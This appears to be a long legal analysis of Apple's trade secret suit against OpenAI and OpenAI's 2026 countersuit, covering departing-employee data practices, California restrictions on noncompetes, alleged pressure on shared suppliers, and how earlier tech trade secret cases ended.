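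Apple's defense is more consistent with its own suit. Apple says it does not have OpenAI's information and did not use Employee X to get it. Neither statement requires a narrower definition of a trade secret. But OpenAI also says it has none of Apple's secrets, and that Tan tells his team not to use other companies' information. Apple did not accept those assurances in August, when it asked for forensic inspections. It will struggle to explain why OpenAI should now accept Apple's policies and Apple's own search.

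Both companies have also shifted their positions on how much detail a trade secret claim needs. In August, OpenAI complained that Apple had not identified its secrets. In October, according to Apple, OpenAI ignored a request to identify its own. Apple asked for specifics within days of hearing about Employee X, while defending a complaint that describes some of its own secrets in very broad categories.

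Each company could also try an "unclean hands" defense, which allows a court to refuse relief to a plaintiff who acted wrongfully. But the wrongdoing has to relate directly to the plaintiff's claim, and Apple's rehiring of one man in June has little to do with a circuit schematic that Liu allegedly used in March.

### The evidence that would decide it

Employee X's phone and personal accounts are the obvious first places to look for evidence. A forensic image could show whether he opened the files after 2 June, forwarded them or copied them to an Apple computer. The October order lets Apple's expert inspect images of OpenAI employees' devices that contain Apple information. OpenAI can ask for a similar inspection of Employee X's devices, and Apple would have difficulty arguing that the request is unreasonable.

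To support its claim about the presentation, OpenAI needs the slides, the list of attendees and any notes they took. The most important evidence is the messages arranging the meeting, which would show whether Apple asked for it and what it wanted to hear. A request for "lessons from your time away" would be much less damaging to Apple than one for OpenAI's product roadmap. If the slides contain OpenAI's images or measurements, Apple will have trouble denying that it received them.

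Apple's hiring records could test the theory about his motive by showing when he began discussing a return. Talks before he joined OpenAI would make the theory much more plausible. If they began in May, he more likely took the job in good faith and collected the files as he was leaving.

OpenAI will have to produce records too. The employee's employment agreement, the access logs and OpenAI's rules on personal devices would show how well OpenAI protected the files and whether he broke a duty by sending them. Bot Mutiny reported that lawyers for both sides agreed in October to produce some documents for outside counsel only. The same restriction would let Apple's outside lawyers examine OpenAI's designs without sharing them with Apple's engineers.

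OpenAI will also want to question Employee X and the vice president of operations in Asia under oath. OpenAI complains that Apple's lawyers have tried to delay discovery about Employee X. If so, that is hard to reconcile with Apple's October offer to help investigate. Employee X may refuse to answer some questions, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime and the Fifth Amendment protects witnesses from incriminating themselves. In a civil case, a judge can sometimes let the jury hold an employee's silence against his employer, so his refusal could hurt Apple.

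## The claim that Apple traps employees who leave for rivals

Unlike its claim about Employee X, which concerns one man, OpenAI's claim about Apple's employment practices covers almost everyone who leaves Apple for a competitor. CBS News reported that OpenAI says Apple can "accuse virtually any departing employee, and their new employer" of theft. There is decent evidence that Apple employees mix work and personal data, but it is much less clear that Apple broke the law by letting this happen, or that OpenAI lost anything because of it.

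### How the alleged trap works

OpenAI says Apple encourages and incentivizes staff to keep work files in their personal iCloud accounts and do business over personal iMessage, according to Shultz. When employees leave, Apple allegedly stops them from separating their work and private data in an orderly way. OpenAI says Apple then keeps accessing their devices and accounts, which lets it "monitor and ensnare departing employees" who join competitors, Inquisitr reported.

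Suppose an engineer signs in to her work Mac with her personal Apple account and lets iCloud sync her documents folder. A test plan she saves at the office also appears on her laptop at home. When she resigns, she returns the Mac, but the plan stays in her account. The Mac still holds her old messages, and if nobody signs her out, it may keep receiving new ones. Apple could find out that she has the plan, which she never decided to take, and perhaps read what she writes to her new colleagues.

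She probably hasn't misappropriated a trade secret, because the DTSA requires improper acquisition, disclosure or use, and she got the plan legitimately while working for Apple. Her contract is a bigger problem. According to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), its Intellectual Property Agreement forbids departing employees to take "any documents, materials, or copies thereof" containing proprietary information. Apple could argue that she broke that promise without realizing it. So OpenAI's theory is a stronger criticism of Apple's contracts than of its trade secret claims.

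OpenAI made an early version of this argument in its August motion to dismiss. In a passage quoted by The Next Web, it said Apple was presenting "the foreseeable consequences of its own systems and policies" as evidence of theft. In November, OpenAI turned this defense into an accusation. That is a much stronger claim, because a careless policy can explain why an employee has a file without the policy being illegal.

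### Evidence that work and private data mix

The best evidence from outside the lawsuit predates OpenAI's hardware business. In August 2021, Zoë Schiffer reported in The Verge that when Jacob Preston joined Apple, a manager told him to link his personal Apple ID to his work account. When he resigned three years later, Apple told him to return his laptop without wiping it, though it held his private messages, tax documents and home loan papers. Preston had no stake in a fight between Apple and OpenAI, and his story closely matches the first half of OpenAI's account.

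Amar Bhakta, who worked in digital advertising at Apple, made similar allegations in a December 2024 lawsuit in California state court. He said Apple's rules push employees to use their personal devices and iCloud accounts for work and to install software that gives Apple access to their private data. According to his complaint, under Apple's written policy, personal data on any device Apple owns or manages can be searched. Bhakta also said Apple had stopped him from speaking publicly about his field and made him remove details of his job from LinkedIn, which would make it harder for him to find another job.

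Apple said that Bhakta's claims lacked merit and that it trains employees every year on their right to discuss pay and working conditions. No reported ruling has decided whether his account is accurate. He sued under the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets a worker seek penalties on the state's behalf for labor code violations, so a win would not establish that Apple harmed a competitor.

In this case, OpenAI could use the written warning he describes to show that Apple expects private data to end up on work devices, while Apple could use it to show that employees knew the company might look at that data.

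Liu's published messages show that on his last day he and a colleague were trying to copy his files, apparently about 200 gigabytes, onto a 64-gigabyte drive. The next morning the colleague was still sending files over AirDrop, Apple's wireless transfer feature, and Liu suggested also copying whatever was in "my apple iCloud folder". The machine stayed signed in to Liu's personal account until 30 January, eight days after he left.

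This supports OpenAI's claim that Apple's work had become mixed up with an engineer's private account, but it does not show that Apple exploited this. Liu himself offered to leave the account connected, and the colleague promised not to look at anything else. When prompted at sign-out, the colleague chose not to keep a copy of Liu's data.

### Leaving the building

OpenAI also blames Apple for escorting people out as soon as they resign. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI says this may not leave them enough time to return devices, move files back to Apple or hand over their work.

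Apple describes a more orderly process, in which employees normally work for two more weeks after giving notice. It says they return their laptops, phones and badges, and are reminded that their duty of confidentiality continues. But it also quotes OpenAI staff warning recruits about the "dreaded walk out", which implies that Apple removes at least some people immediately.

Both descriptions could be accurate if Apple mainly escorts out employees who say they are joining a competitor. That would be a sensible precaution, since such an employee can do a lot of damage in two weeks. It would also leave the people Apple is most likely to suspect later with the least time to sort out their files.

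Apple says many people leaving for OpenAI have skipped their notice period and ignored Apple's security staff. Anyone who did so can hardly blame Apple for a rushed exit. OpenAI would answer that they were avoiding a hostile process. It has some support from Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who says in Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope* that "coaching" Apple employees on how to leave isn't illegal in California and may be good business practice.

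Liu's own departure was untidy. On 23 January the colleague wrote of having to press "the sad button in workday", apparently the step in Apple's personnel software that would record the departure, before the file transfer was complete. That fits OpenAI's complaint about time. But Apple says Liu didn't respond when it tried to schedule an exit interview and confirm that he had returned his devices. He also kept a MacBook until August, which lack of time can't explain.

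### Liu's personal messages

OpenAI, Tan and Liu say that Apple built its lawsuit on unauthorized monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he had left, Inquisitr reported.

Apple says it found the messages on its own equipment. In its complaint, it repeatedly describes them as "left on" Apple-issued work laptops, and it says two of the most damaging, about the other computer and about getting into the network storage, were on a laptop issued to one of Liu's former colleagues. That colleague was evidently Peng, who still worked at Apple and was the person Liu was writing to. If Apple read Peng's copy of the conversation on Peng's work computer, it didn't need to enter Liu's account.

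The dates support Apple on one point. The colleague copying Liu's files signed out of his iCloud account on 30 January, and Liu wrote about the network storage around 9 February. Unless iMessage stayed connected separately, Apple must have found that message somewhere else. Forensic records should show which machine it came from, which account was signed in, and when an investigator opened it. Searching a laptop Peng had returned would be quite different from watching a conversation live.

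The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting electronic communications, but in Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines (2002) the Ninth Circuit held that this means acquiring them during transmission. Reading messages already saved on a laptop would not count as interception. The Stored Communications Act covers messages held by a service such as an email provider, and several courts have declined to extend it to data on a person's own device. The Act also exempts access authorized by the company that provides the service. Because Apple runs iCloud and iMessage, it might try to rely on that exemption even if it had looked in an employee's account. That defense would be embarrassing for a company that promotes its products as private, and California's computer crime law, which has no identical exemption, could still apply.

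Sunbelt Rentals v. Victor (2014), from the same federal district, is an awkward precedent for OpenAI. Victor had linked his personal Apple account to an iPhone issued by his employer, Sunbelt. After he left for a competitor, his new text messages kept arriving on the old phone, and Sunbelt read them. Sunbelt sued him, and he countersued for invasion of privacy and unlawful access. The judge dismissed his counterclaims, reasoning that Victor had caused the messages to reach the phone by failing to unlink his account.

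OpenAI could try to distinguish Sunbelt by arguing that Apple, unlike Sunbelt, told its employees to link their accounts and then made the accounts hard to separate. This trap theory would shift responsibility for the link from the employee to the employer. But it would not help much with messages that Liu knowingly sent to someone at Apple, if that is how Apple got them.

No report identifies which of the twelve counterclaims, if any, depend on the messages. OpenAI could use unlawful access as a basis for its unfair competition claim. But Liu would be the more natural plaintiff, since the private messages were his. OpenAI would have a better claim of its own if Apple had also read confidential information about OpenAI's work. This is plausible, because Liu warned his colleague in January that "my new company stuff" might show up on the laptop.

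The accusation may mainly be a defense. Tan and Liu, according to Shultz, have responded to Apple's allegations by saying that some of the communications were personal and that Apple obtained them only through unauthorized access. Even if they are right, the jury may see the messages. Federal courts have no general rule that excludes evidence from a civil trial because a private company obtained it improperly, although a judge can punish serious misconduct.

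### What California employers can forbid

California's Section 16600 voids most restraints on working in a lawful profession. Its exceptions are mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Most other states enforce a noncompete agreement if a judge considers its length and scope reasonable.

The leading case is Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm, had agreed that for eighteen months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served. The firm argued that the restriction was narrow and left him free to work for almost anyone else. The California Supreme Court disagreed and held that even a partial restraint is void unless a statutory exception applies. It did not decide how far an employer may go to protect trade secrets.

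The legislature added two sections that took effect in January 2024. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to put a void noncompete in an employment contract. It also required employers to notify affected workers by 14 February 2024 that such terms were void. A violation counts as unfair competition. Section 16600.5 bars employers from trying to enforce a void agreement, regardless of where or when the employee signed it, and lets current, former and prospective employees sue for damages and legal fees.

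Rival employers are not on that list, so OpenAI would have to bring its claim under the Unfair Competition Law and show that it lost money or property. Tan and Liu are on the list, and Apple is suing both for breach of contract. If a term Apple relies on turned out to be void, they could argue that Apple broke section 16600.5 by trying to enforce it.

Employers in California can still impose several kinds of restriction.

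| Term | Position in California |
|---|---|
| No work for a competitor after leaving | Void, and unlawful to include in most employment contracts |
| No soliciting the former employer's customers | Generally void after Edwards |
| No recruiting former colleagues | Contested. A state appeals court upheld such a term in Loral v. Moyes (1985), but another voided one in AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare Services (2018), and some federal judges have followed the later case. |
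| No competing while still employed | Generally lawful |
| No use or disclosure of confidential information | Lawful, unless the term is so broad that it works as a noncompete |
| Return of devices and documents | Lawful |

California courts also reject the theory of "inevitable disclosure", under which an employer can stop an employee from taking a new job because the employee would inevitably use its secrets there. A state appeals court rejected the theory in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002), saying it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a noncompete after the fact.

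### The terms OpenAI attacks

OpenAI's lawyers complain of "expansive employment restraints", but no report of the filing quotes a clause that bars anyone from joining a competitor. The terms on public record, which come from Apple's complaint, require employees to return documents. They also bar employees, during and after their employment, from using or disclosing proprietary information, or letting anyone else do so, without Apple's consent.

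As written, these are ordinary confidentiality terms. OpenAI's best argument against them would probably rest on Brown v. TGS Management (2020), which concerned a confidentiality agreement covering almost everything an employee might know about his employer's kind of securities trading. A state appeals court held the agreement void under section 16600 because it effectively barred him from ever working in that field again.

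Whether Apple's agreement goes that far depends on how Apple defines proprietary information. Its complaint gives OpenAI's argument some support. Besides broad categories of engineering and supply-chain secrets, Apple claims secrecy for project assignments and "aggregated personnel information", because a competitor could use them to decide whom to recruit. A former manager who remembers which engineers are good at batteries might reasonably wonder whether she may tell her new employer.

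Apple has not asked the court to stop anyone from working at OpenAI. A judge could uphold the clause by reading "proprietary information" narrowly, or enforce it except where it covers general know-how. Either result would leave Apple free to sue over a downloaded presentation, so a partly successful challenge to the contracts might not help Liu much.

In September 2024, lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organize, issued a complaint accusing Apple of imposing unlawful confidentiality, nondisclosure and noncompete terms and overly broad rules on misconduct and social media. The complaint arose from charges that Ashley Gjøvik, a former engineering program manager, filed in 2021. In October 2024, the board's lawyers issued a second complaint about employees' use of Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the firing of an employee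 activist. Apple denied breaking the law.

These complaints were accusations by the agency's prosecutors. Bloomberg reported that in September 2025, after President Trump had replaced the board's general counsel, the agency withdrew many of the allegations against Apple, including ones about confidentiality rules and surveillance. OpenAI can no longer cite a pending federal prosecution of the rules, although the withdrawal is not a ruling that they were lawful.

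Even at its strongest, the labor board's case would have been only loosely related to OpenAI's claim. Federal labor law protects employees who discuss pay and working conditions with one another. A rule can violate that law by discouraging these discussions without making it harder to take a job at OpenAI.

### Apple's reply

Apple answers that it sued over deliberate taking, not "inadvertent retention". In August, it described its complaint as being about "specific individuals taking specific Apple trade secrets in specific ways", 9to5Mac reported. Apple can concede that many former employees have old files in iCloud and still argue that Liu did something different.

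The facts of Liu's case support this reply. According to Apple, the files he downloaded were in a network storage system hosted by another company, and in March Liu referred to "our team box folder". The files did not just end up in his personal iCloud account while he was at work. OpenAI can blame Apple for failing to close his access, but mixing work and personal accounts did not cause the downloads.

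Apple also has to guard its trade secrets to keep legal protection for them. If a company ignores signs of a leak, an opponent could later argue in court that it did not take reasonable measures. OpenAI is already making that argument against Apple. Apple can fairly say that OpenAI is attacking it both for protecting its information too loosely and for investigating too aggressively. OpenAI itself examined Employee X's transfers after he left, and then accused both him and his new employer.

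OpenAI's two criticisms could both be true. An employer could be careless with files every day and become strict only when someone joins a rival, which is roughly what OpenAI means by a trap. To prove that Apple does this, OpenAI would have to show that Apple enforces its rules selectively.

So far Apple has sued two of the roughly 400 people who moved to OpenAI and accused at least 11 others, or about one in thirty altogether. OpenAI claims only that Apple could accuse almost anyone, so the low number doesn't refute the claim, but it suggests that Apple has been choosing its targets by something other than past employment at Apple. They might be the worst offenders, or the people most useful to OpenAI.

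Apple's treatment of Wang also counts somewhat against the idea of a trap. He offered to cooperate when Apple's lawyers contacted him in February, and Apple did not name him as a defendant in July. An employer trying to trap him would have had less reason to give him a chance to fix the problem first. Still, a letter from Apple's outside lawyers is alarming to receive in a new job, and other engineers may have heard about it.

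The DTSA already offers some protection against baseless accusations, since a court can order a plaintiff who brings a misappropriation claim in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees. Apple would probably say this is the proper remedy for an abusive accusation. OpenAI would have a hard time winning fees here, given what Judge Davila said in October about Apple's request for an injunction. A fee award also does nothing for an engineer who stays at Apple because she fears being accused.

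OpenAI's account of personal iCloud use may help it more as a defense than as a counterclaim, because a company-wide habit of storing secrets in personal accounts would be better evidence of carelessness than a single software bug. But Apple could keep its protection for files in the restricted network storage even if it had been careless with other documents.

### Were workers deterred?

OpenAI says Apple is trying to intimidate employees who are considering jobs at other technology companies, yet it also says 400 people have left Apple to join it. That number weakens the claim that employees can "never leave", but it doesn't rule out deterrence, because it counts only those who were willing to go. Without Apple's practices, OpenAI might have hired a few more people or twice as many.

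Recruiting records could be more informative. OpenAI should know how many Apple employees it approached, how many received offers, and how many accepted. It could compare those numbers with the numbers for Google or Meta candidates who were offered similar jobs and pay. If Apple candidates turned OpenAI down much more often, and said at the time that they feared being accused of theft, that would be good evidence. Messages written before the countersuit would be more persuasive than statements lawyers collected afterwards. Signs that OpenAI had to pay Apple candidates extra or promise to cover their legal costs would also help it show that it lost money.

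The timing makes OpenAI's claim harder to prove. Suppose 60 of every 100 candidates from Apple accepted OpenAI's offers before Apple sued on 10 July 2026 and only 40 did afterwards, while the rate for candidates from other companies stayed the same. The drop would suggest that the lawsuit had scared people. But the law broadly protects Apple's right to sue, so OpenAI needs to show that the contracts, exit procedures and account policies deterred people by themselves. Hundreds of Apple employees moved to OpenAI while those were in place.

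Apple's internal records could settle whether the practices were meant to deter employees from leaving. It would be most useful to compare engineers who left for OpenAI with engineers who had similar access but left for companies that don't compete with Apple. If security staff searched the laptops of the first group and routinely ignored personal iCloud files kept by the second, OpenAI would have evidence of selective enforcement. Apple could answer that some difference in treatment is reasonable because a secret is in more danger at a competitor. Apple would find it much harder to explain an email from an executive proposing to make an example of people who join OpenAI.

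## The claim that Apple threatened shared suppliers

OpenAI accuses Apple of "coercing and threatening" companies that make hardware for both of them, Faisal reports. Gizchina's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Trade Secrets* (2026) calls this the more serious part of the countersuit. OpenAI should find losses from the alleged threats easier to prove than losses from Apple's employment practices, because a factory that raises its price or cancels a job leaves records. But so far, the only public account of what the unnamed suppliers did and said comes from OpenAI.

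### What OpenAI alleges

OpenAI says Apple demanded that suppliers identify their OpenAI projects and the employees assigned to them. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft As AI Hardware Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, Apple wanted the identities, locations and responsibilities of employees with previous Apple experience. Apple then allegedly tried to keep people associated with OpenAI off future assignments, presumably on Apple products.

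That could work without any threat to the supplier itself. If a technician believes that one OpenAI job will keep her off Apple work for years, she will ask her boss to give the job to someone else, and the supplier will struggle to staff the project.

Apple also allegedly pressed at least one vendor to stop working with OpenAI altogether. Gulf News quotes the filing as saying that one supplier, possibly the same company, dropped planned work "because of threats from Apple". Another supplier moved OpenAI's production to a night shift. The Free Press Journal describes it as a specialist finishing firm and says the change raised manufacturing costs. Others allegedly rescheduled meetings with OpenAI so that Apple would not see them.

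*OpenAI countersues Apple, accusing it of pressuring suppliers* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the claim as Apple pressuring suppliers to avoid OpenAI's hardware, but only one or two of the reported incidents involve a supplier turning down work. In the others, suppliers kept working with OpenAI but tried to hide their meetings with it or moved its production to a night shift.

Neither the filing nor the reports name the suppliers. The reports also give no dates and quote nothing an Apple employee said to a supplier. The allegation about the night shift is the most useful because production schedules and invoices can confirm it. The suppliers' fear is weaker evidence because a small company may fear a huge customer that has never threatened it.

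Apple's lawsuit could also have made suppliers cautious. Three days after Apple sued, iClarified's *Apple Lawsuit Threatens to Derail OpenAI's Push for an iPhone Rival* (2026) predicted that the case could complicate OpenAI's supplier relationships. Suppliers who read Apple's accusation that OpenAI had misled a metal-finishing supplier had good reason to be wary of working with OpenAI. As with its claim about employees, OpenAI needs to show that Apple applied pressure separate from the lawsuit, and evidence of threats made before 10 July would help it most.

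### Why suppliers depend on Apple

Apple pays other companies to make almost everything it sells. Its annual report for fiscal 2024 listed about $53 billion in manufacturing purchase obligations, nearly all payable within a year.

Apple sometimes pays suppliers long in advance. In 2005 it announced that it would prepay $1.25 billion for flash memory, and in January 2011 it told investors it expected to spend about $3.9 billion over two years on prepayments and equipment under agreements with three suppliers. A prepayment helps a supplier build a production line, and in return Apple can reserve what the line makes. Apple also buys tooling and machines for its suppliers' factories. A newcomer may therefore find that a factory has the right skills but that its best equipment belongs to Apple.

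One failed deal shows how strict the terms can be. In 2013 Apple agreed to advance $578 million to GT Advanced Technologies, which was to make sapphire for Apple's devices. GT filed for bankruptcy a year later. GT said in court filings that it could not sell the sapphire to Apple's competitors, that Apple did not have to buy any, and that GT could owe $50 million for each breach of confidentiality. GT had an interest in blaming Apple, and the deal was unusually large, so other suppliers' contracts may be much milder.

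Suppliers also know that losing Apple's business can hurt a company. In April 2017 the British chip designer Imagination Technologies announced that Apple, which provided about half its revenue, would stop using its technology within two years. Imagination's shares fell by more than 60 percent that day.

Apple has less power over suppliers it cannot easily replace, such as Foxconn, which assembles a large share of the world's iPhones. If Apple suddenly pulled its orders from Foxconn, it would have few phones to sell. A threat would work better against a small, specialized company, such as a finishing firm. Apple's importance to its suppliers makes OpenAI's allegation believable, but is not evidence that Apple threatened anyone.

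### The manufacturers reported to be working with OpenAI

Gizchina notes that earlier reports pointed to assemblers such as Luxshare, a Chinese company that also builds Apple products. In September 2025 The Information reported that Luxshare had agreed to assemble at least one OpenAI device. It also reported that OpenAI had approached Goertek, another Chinese manufacturer that works for Apple, about components such as speaker modules. Luxshare has reported that one customer, widely understood to be Apple, brings in about 70 percent of its sales.

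Around the end of 2025, Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported that OpenAI had moved production of a planned device from Luxshare to Foxconn because it did not want the device made in China. If so, at least one change in OpenAI's supply chain was unrelated to Apple.

No report identifies Luxshare, Goertek or Foxconn as a company that Apple threatened. None is an obvious match for the finishing firm either, since all three are large manufacturers with many lines of business.

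### The law of interference

California protects an existing contract more strongly than business a company merely expects to get.

To prove that Apple deliberately disrupted a contract with a supplier, OpenAI can show either that Apple meant to disrupt it or that Apple knew disruption was substantially certain. Under California's standard jury instructions, making the contract more expensive or difficult to perform counts as disruption, even if the supplier doesn't break it.

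The night shift fits this rule well, because the finishing firm apparently kept working for OpenAI but at a higher cost. The Free Press Journal does not say whether OpenAI or the supplier paid the extra cost, and OpenAI still has to show that it did.

If OpenAI had a firm contract with a supplier, it doesn't have to show that Apple's pressure on that supplier was illegal apart from inducing a breach. A company can normally stop buying from a supplier whenever its own contracts allow. But the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats a threat to stop buying as one way of inducing a supplier to break a contract with someone else. In Imperial Ice v. Rossier (1941), the California Supreme Court held that a company may not induce a breach of contract just to get ahead of a rival.

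If OpenAI only expected the business, Della Penna requires it to show that Apple's conduct was wrongful apart from the interference. Under Korea Supply, the conduct must violate a statute, regulation, common-law rule or other determinable legal standard. Bribery, fraud and defamation meet this test, but hard bargaining does not, even if the aim is to hurt a competitor.

Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen (2020) concerned a contract to develop a drug for a neurological disorder. Ixchel's partner, Forward, could end the contract at any time on sixty days' notice. Biogen, which sold a drug with the same active ingredient, paid Forward $1.25 billion to settle a patent dispute, on terms that required Forward to stop developing such drugs. Forward left the project, and Ixchel sued Biogen for interference.

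The California Supreme Court held that Ixchel had to prove an independently wrongful act, even though it had a signed contract. The court reasoned that a company whose partner can leave at any time can do little more than hope the relationship continues, and that competitors should be free to offer the partner something better.

Electronics companies often sign a general agreement with a manufacturer and then place separate purchase orders, and their forecasts of later orders may not be binding. The "planned work" that one supplier dropped may have been only a forecast. If so, or if the supplier could end its agreement at will, a threat by Apple to take its own business elsewhere would probably not be enough to support OpenAI's claim.

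OpenAI may also be able to use Ixchel to get around this problem. The court held that section 16600, the statute that voids noncompete agreements for employees, also applies to agreements between businesses. If Apple got a supplier to agree not to work for OpenAI, OpenAI could argue that the agreement was an illegal restraint and therefore the wrongful act it needs. But the court said judges should test business agreements under a rule of reason, by considering whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps. OpenAI would therefore need evidence about the wider market, much as in an antitrust case.

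### Whether OpenAI makes an antitrust claim

OpenAI does not appear to have made an antitrust claim. Faisal lists three kinds of claim, none of them antitrust, though the list may be incomplete. Gizchina writes more loosely that OpenAI accuses Apple of breaking California's "competition rules". This probably means the Unfair Competition Law, but it could also describe the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust statute.

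In a passage that *OpenAI стверджує, що Apple тиснула на постачальників* (Сизов, 2026) translates into Ukrainian, OpenAI argues that Apple cannot lawfully use its power over suppliers and engineers to shut out rival buyers and employers. This language would suit an antitrust complaint, but OpenAI can also make the argument under the "unfair" branch of the UCL.

Without an antitrust claim, OpenAI cannot recover the triple damages that federal and California antitrust law provide. If it proved that Apple's threats cost it $20 million, an antitrust verdict would be worth $60 million plus legal fees. On its interference claim, it could recover the $20 million plus any punitive damages.

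OpenAI may have decided that the extra money did not justify having to prove more. An agreement that ties up a supplier generally violates antitrust law only if it closes off a substantial share of the market, as the Supreme Court held in Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal (1961). In Omega Environmental v. Gilbarco (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that closing off 38 percent was not enough to condemn agreements that were short and easy to end. Many factories can assemble a speaker, so OpenAI might do better with a narrower market, such as high-volume finishing of metal cases. It would still need to show that Apple had tied up much of that capacity, and one supplier that dropped a job and another that works at night would fall far short of showing that.

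If discovery showed that Apple's contracts bar many suppliers from working for OpenAI, OpenAI could ask Judge Davila for permission to add an antitrust claim. He might be reluctant to allow it with a trial due in July 2027.

### Apple's answer

Apple denies that it has tried to squeeze OpenAI out of device manufacturing, according to Gizchina, which paraphrases the denial rather than quoting it. Apple does not seem to have said whether it asked suppliers for the names of people working on OpenAI projects or warned any supplier that it could lose orders.

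Apple's complaint offers the start of a better answer by alleging, as Fortune reported, that the defendants took details about the vendors and contractors in Apple's supply chain. Suppliers hold many of Apple's secrets, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires Apple to take reasonable measures to protect those secrets. If Apple believed that OpenAI was getting its methods through factories, it had good reason to ask which people who knew those methods were now working for OpenAI.

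The Free Press Journal describes a demand for the names of people with Apple experience, while Gulf News describes a demand for the names of everyone on an OpenAI project. The Free Press Journal's version helps Apple because it looks more like an effort to protect secrets. Apple could also say that keeping a technician who has worked for one customer off a rival customer's work is an ordinary precaution.

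Apple may have a defense specific to the night-shift allegation. It says its contracts with the supplier in the metal-finishing dispute restrict the use of certain facilities for other customers. No report establishes that this supplier is the night-shift firm, but if it is, Apple may only have been insisting on terms the supplier had already accepted. California courts recognize a defense of justification that can cover a company acting in good faith and by proper means to protect its legal rights.

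Finally, Apple may generally choose whom it does business with and announce its conditions in advance, a right the Supreme Court has recognized for companies since United States v. Colgate (1919). This is a good defense to an antitrust claim and to a claim over expected business, but it is much weaker if Apple used its orders to make a supplier break a firm contract.

Protecting secrets also does not explain everything OpenAI alleges. Apple could protect its methods by requiring separate teams, locked production areas and inspections. It would struggle to justify demanding that a vendor drop all its OpenAI work, including jobs that used nothing of Apple's.

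OpenAI presumably required its suppliers to keep its projects confidential. If Apple knew this and still pressed a supplier for information about them, it may have induced a breach of contract, even if it never mentioned its own orders. Apple would probably reply that California's trade secrets act displaces such a claim.

### A hypothetical conversation

Suppose a metal-finishing company gets 60 percent of its revenue from Apple. It has also signed a one-year contract, which it cannot cancel, to polish and coat 200,000 speaker cases for OpenAI. An Apple manager visits and says he has heard about the OpenAI job.

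If an Apple representative asks a shared supplier which employees know Apple's coating process and wants them kept off the OpenAI job, he is probably within Apple's rights. The same is true if he points out that Apple's contract reserves one of the production lines and asks the supplier to stop running OpenAI's cases on it. Apple is enforcing a right it already had, even though OpenAI may have to pay more because its work moves to the night shift.

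If Apple has no such right and the manager knows it, he is lying to disrupt OpenAI's contract. If the night shift adds 80 cents to the cost of each case and the company passes this on to OpenAI, OpenAI would then have a simple claim for $160,000.

The manager could also say, without asking for anything, that Apple will send next year's orders to another plant. That is probably lawful, even if he is annoyed about OpenAI. But if he says, "Drop OpenAI or you lose our orders," and the company cancels its contract with OpenAI, Apple has probably committed interference.

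If OpenAI's contract instead let the company leave on thirty days' notice, and the company gave notice after the manager made the same threat, OpenAI would lose the same business. After Ixchel, however, its interference claim would probably fail unless it could show that Apple did something else unlawful. The threat might still support a claim for an injunction under the UCL, but OpenAI would need to show that it significantly threatened competition.

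If the manager asks for OpenAI's drawings, his request is improper under either contract, and Apple could face a trade secret claim if it gets them. If he doesn't mention OpenAI, but the owner gets nervous and cancels the job, OpenAI has no interference claim against Apple.

### The evidence that would decide the supplier claim

OpenAI's contracts with its suppliers are the first documents to read. They would show whether the suppliers had committed to the work and how easily they could leave. Those terms would determine whether OpenAI has to prove a separate wrongful act. Apple's contracts with the same companies would show whether it had reserved equipment, restricted work for competitors or gained a right to ask about staff.

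Suppliers' statements to OpenAI may not be enough to prove that Apple threatened them. If a factory manager wrote to OpenAI that he was canceling because Apple had threatened him, a jury might be able to consider the message as evidence of his motive, but hearsay rules would generally bar it as proof that Apple had made the threat. To prove the threat, OpenAI needs testimony from someone who heard it or a message from Apple itself.

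Suppliers will be reluctant witnesses if they are as frightened as OpenAI says. OpenAI can subpoena companies in the United States, but many of the likely witnesses are probably in Asia. China does not allow foreign lawyers to take depositions on its territory, and its data security law requires companies to get official approval before giving a foreign court data stored in China. OpenAI could ask for help through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad, but this could easily take longer than the months left before trial.

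Apple's records are the most practical source of evidence on this claim. Emails from its operations staff could show what they asked suppliers for and why. An instruction to find out who had seen Apple's coating process would support Apple, while one to keep OpenAI from finding a factory would support OpenAI, especially if it came before Apple had any evidence of theft.

Factory schedules could also show what replaced OpenAI's work during the day. If more iPhone orders filled the line, the supplier may simply have put its bigger customer first, but Apple would find it much harder to explain an empty line.

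It would also help to know how Apple treats suppliers that work for Samsung, Google or Meta. If it has asked them for the same employee lists and separation of teams for years, its questions about OpenAI look like routine security. If it made these demands only after OpenAI announced its hardware plans, OpenAI could argue that Apple was reacting to a new competitor. Apple would answer that it had a new reason to worry, because OpenAI was hiring hundreds of people who knew Apple's suppliers.

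## How earlier trade-secret cases between technology companies ended

Technology companies have fought several similar cases since 2017, and none of the five below produced a verdict. Apple filed two of them over engineers who left to design chips elsewhere, and two were against OpenAI. Apple v. Williams was a contract case and iyO v. OpenAI began as a trademark case, but both raised questions that have come up again between Apple and OpenAI.

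| Case | Filed | What the plaintiff alleged | Early court orders | Defendant's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo v. Uber | February 2017 | An engineer took more than 14,000 files to a startup that Uber bought. | May 2017: Uber must return the files and keep the engineer off related work. | Denied receiving or using any secrets. | Settled 9 February 2018, during trial, for Uber shares worth about $245 million. Lasted about a year. |
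| Apple v. Rivos | Spring 2022 | Engineers took gigabytes of chip specifications and designs. | No injunction reported. | Countersued over Apple's limits on employees. | Settlement agreement in February 2024, with an inspection of Rivos's systems. No payment reported. Lasted about 21 months. |
| Apple v. Williams | August 2019 | A chip executive planned a rival company and recruited for it while at Apple. | No injunction reported. | Accused Apple of spying on his texts and obstructing his hiring. | Apple dropped the suit in April 2023 without giving a reason. Lasted over three and a half years. |
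| xAI v. OpenAI | 24 September 2025 | Former employees took source code and data center secrets to OpenAI. | None against OpenAI. A restraining order bound one engineer in a separate suit. | Denied acquiring, using or knowing of the secrets. | Dismissed for good on 15 June 2026. Lasted just under nine months. |
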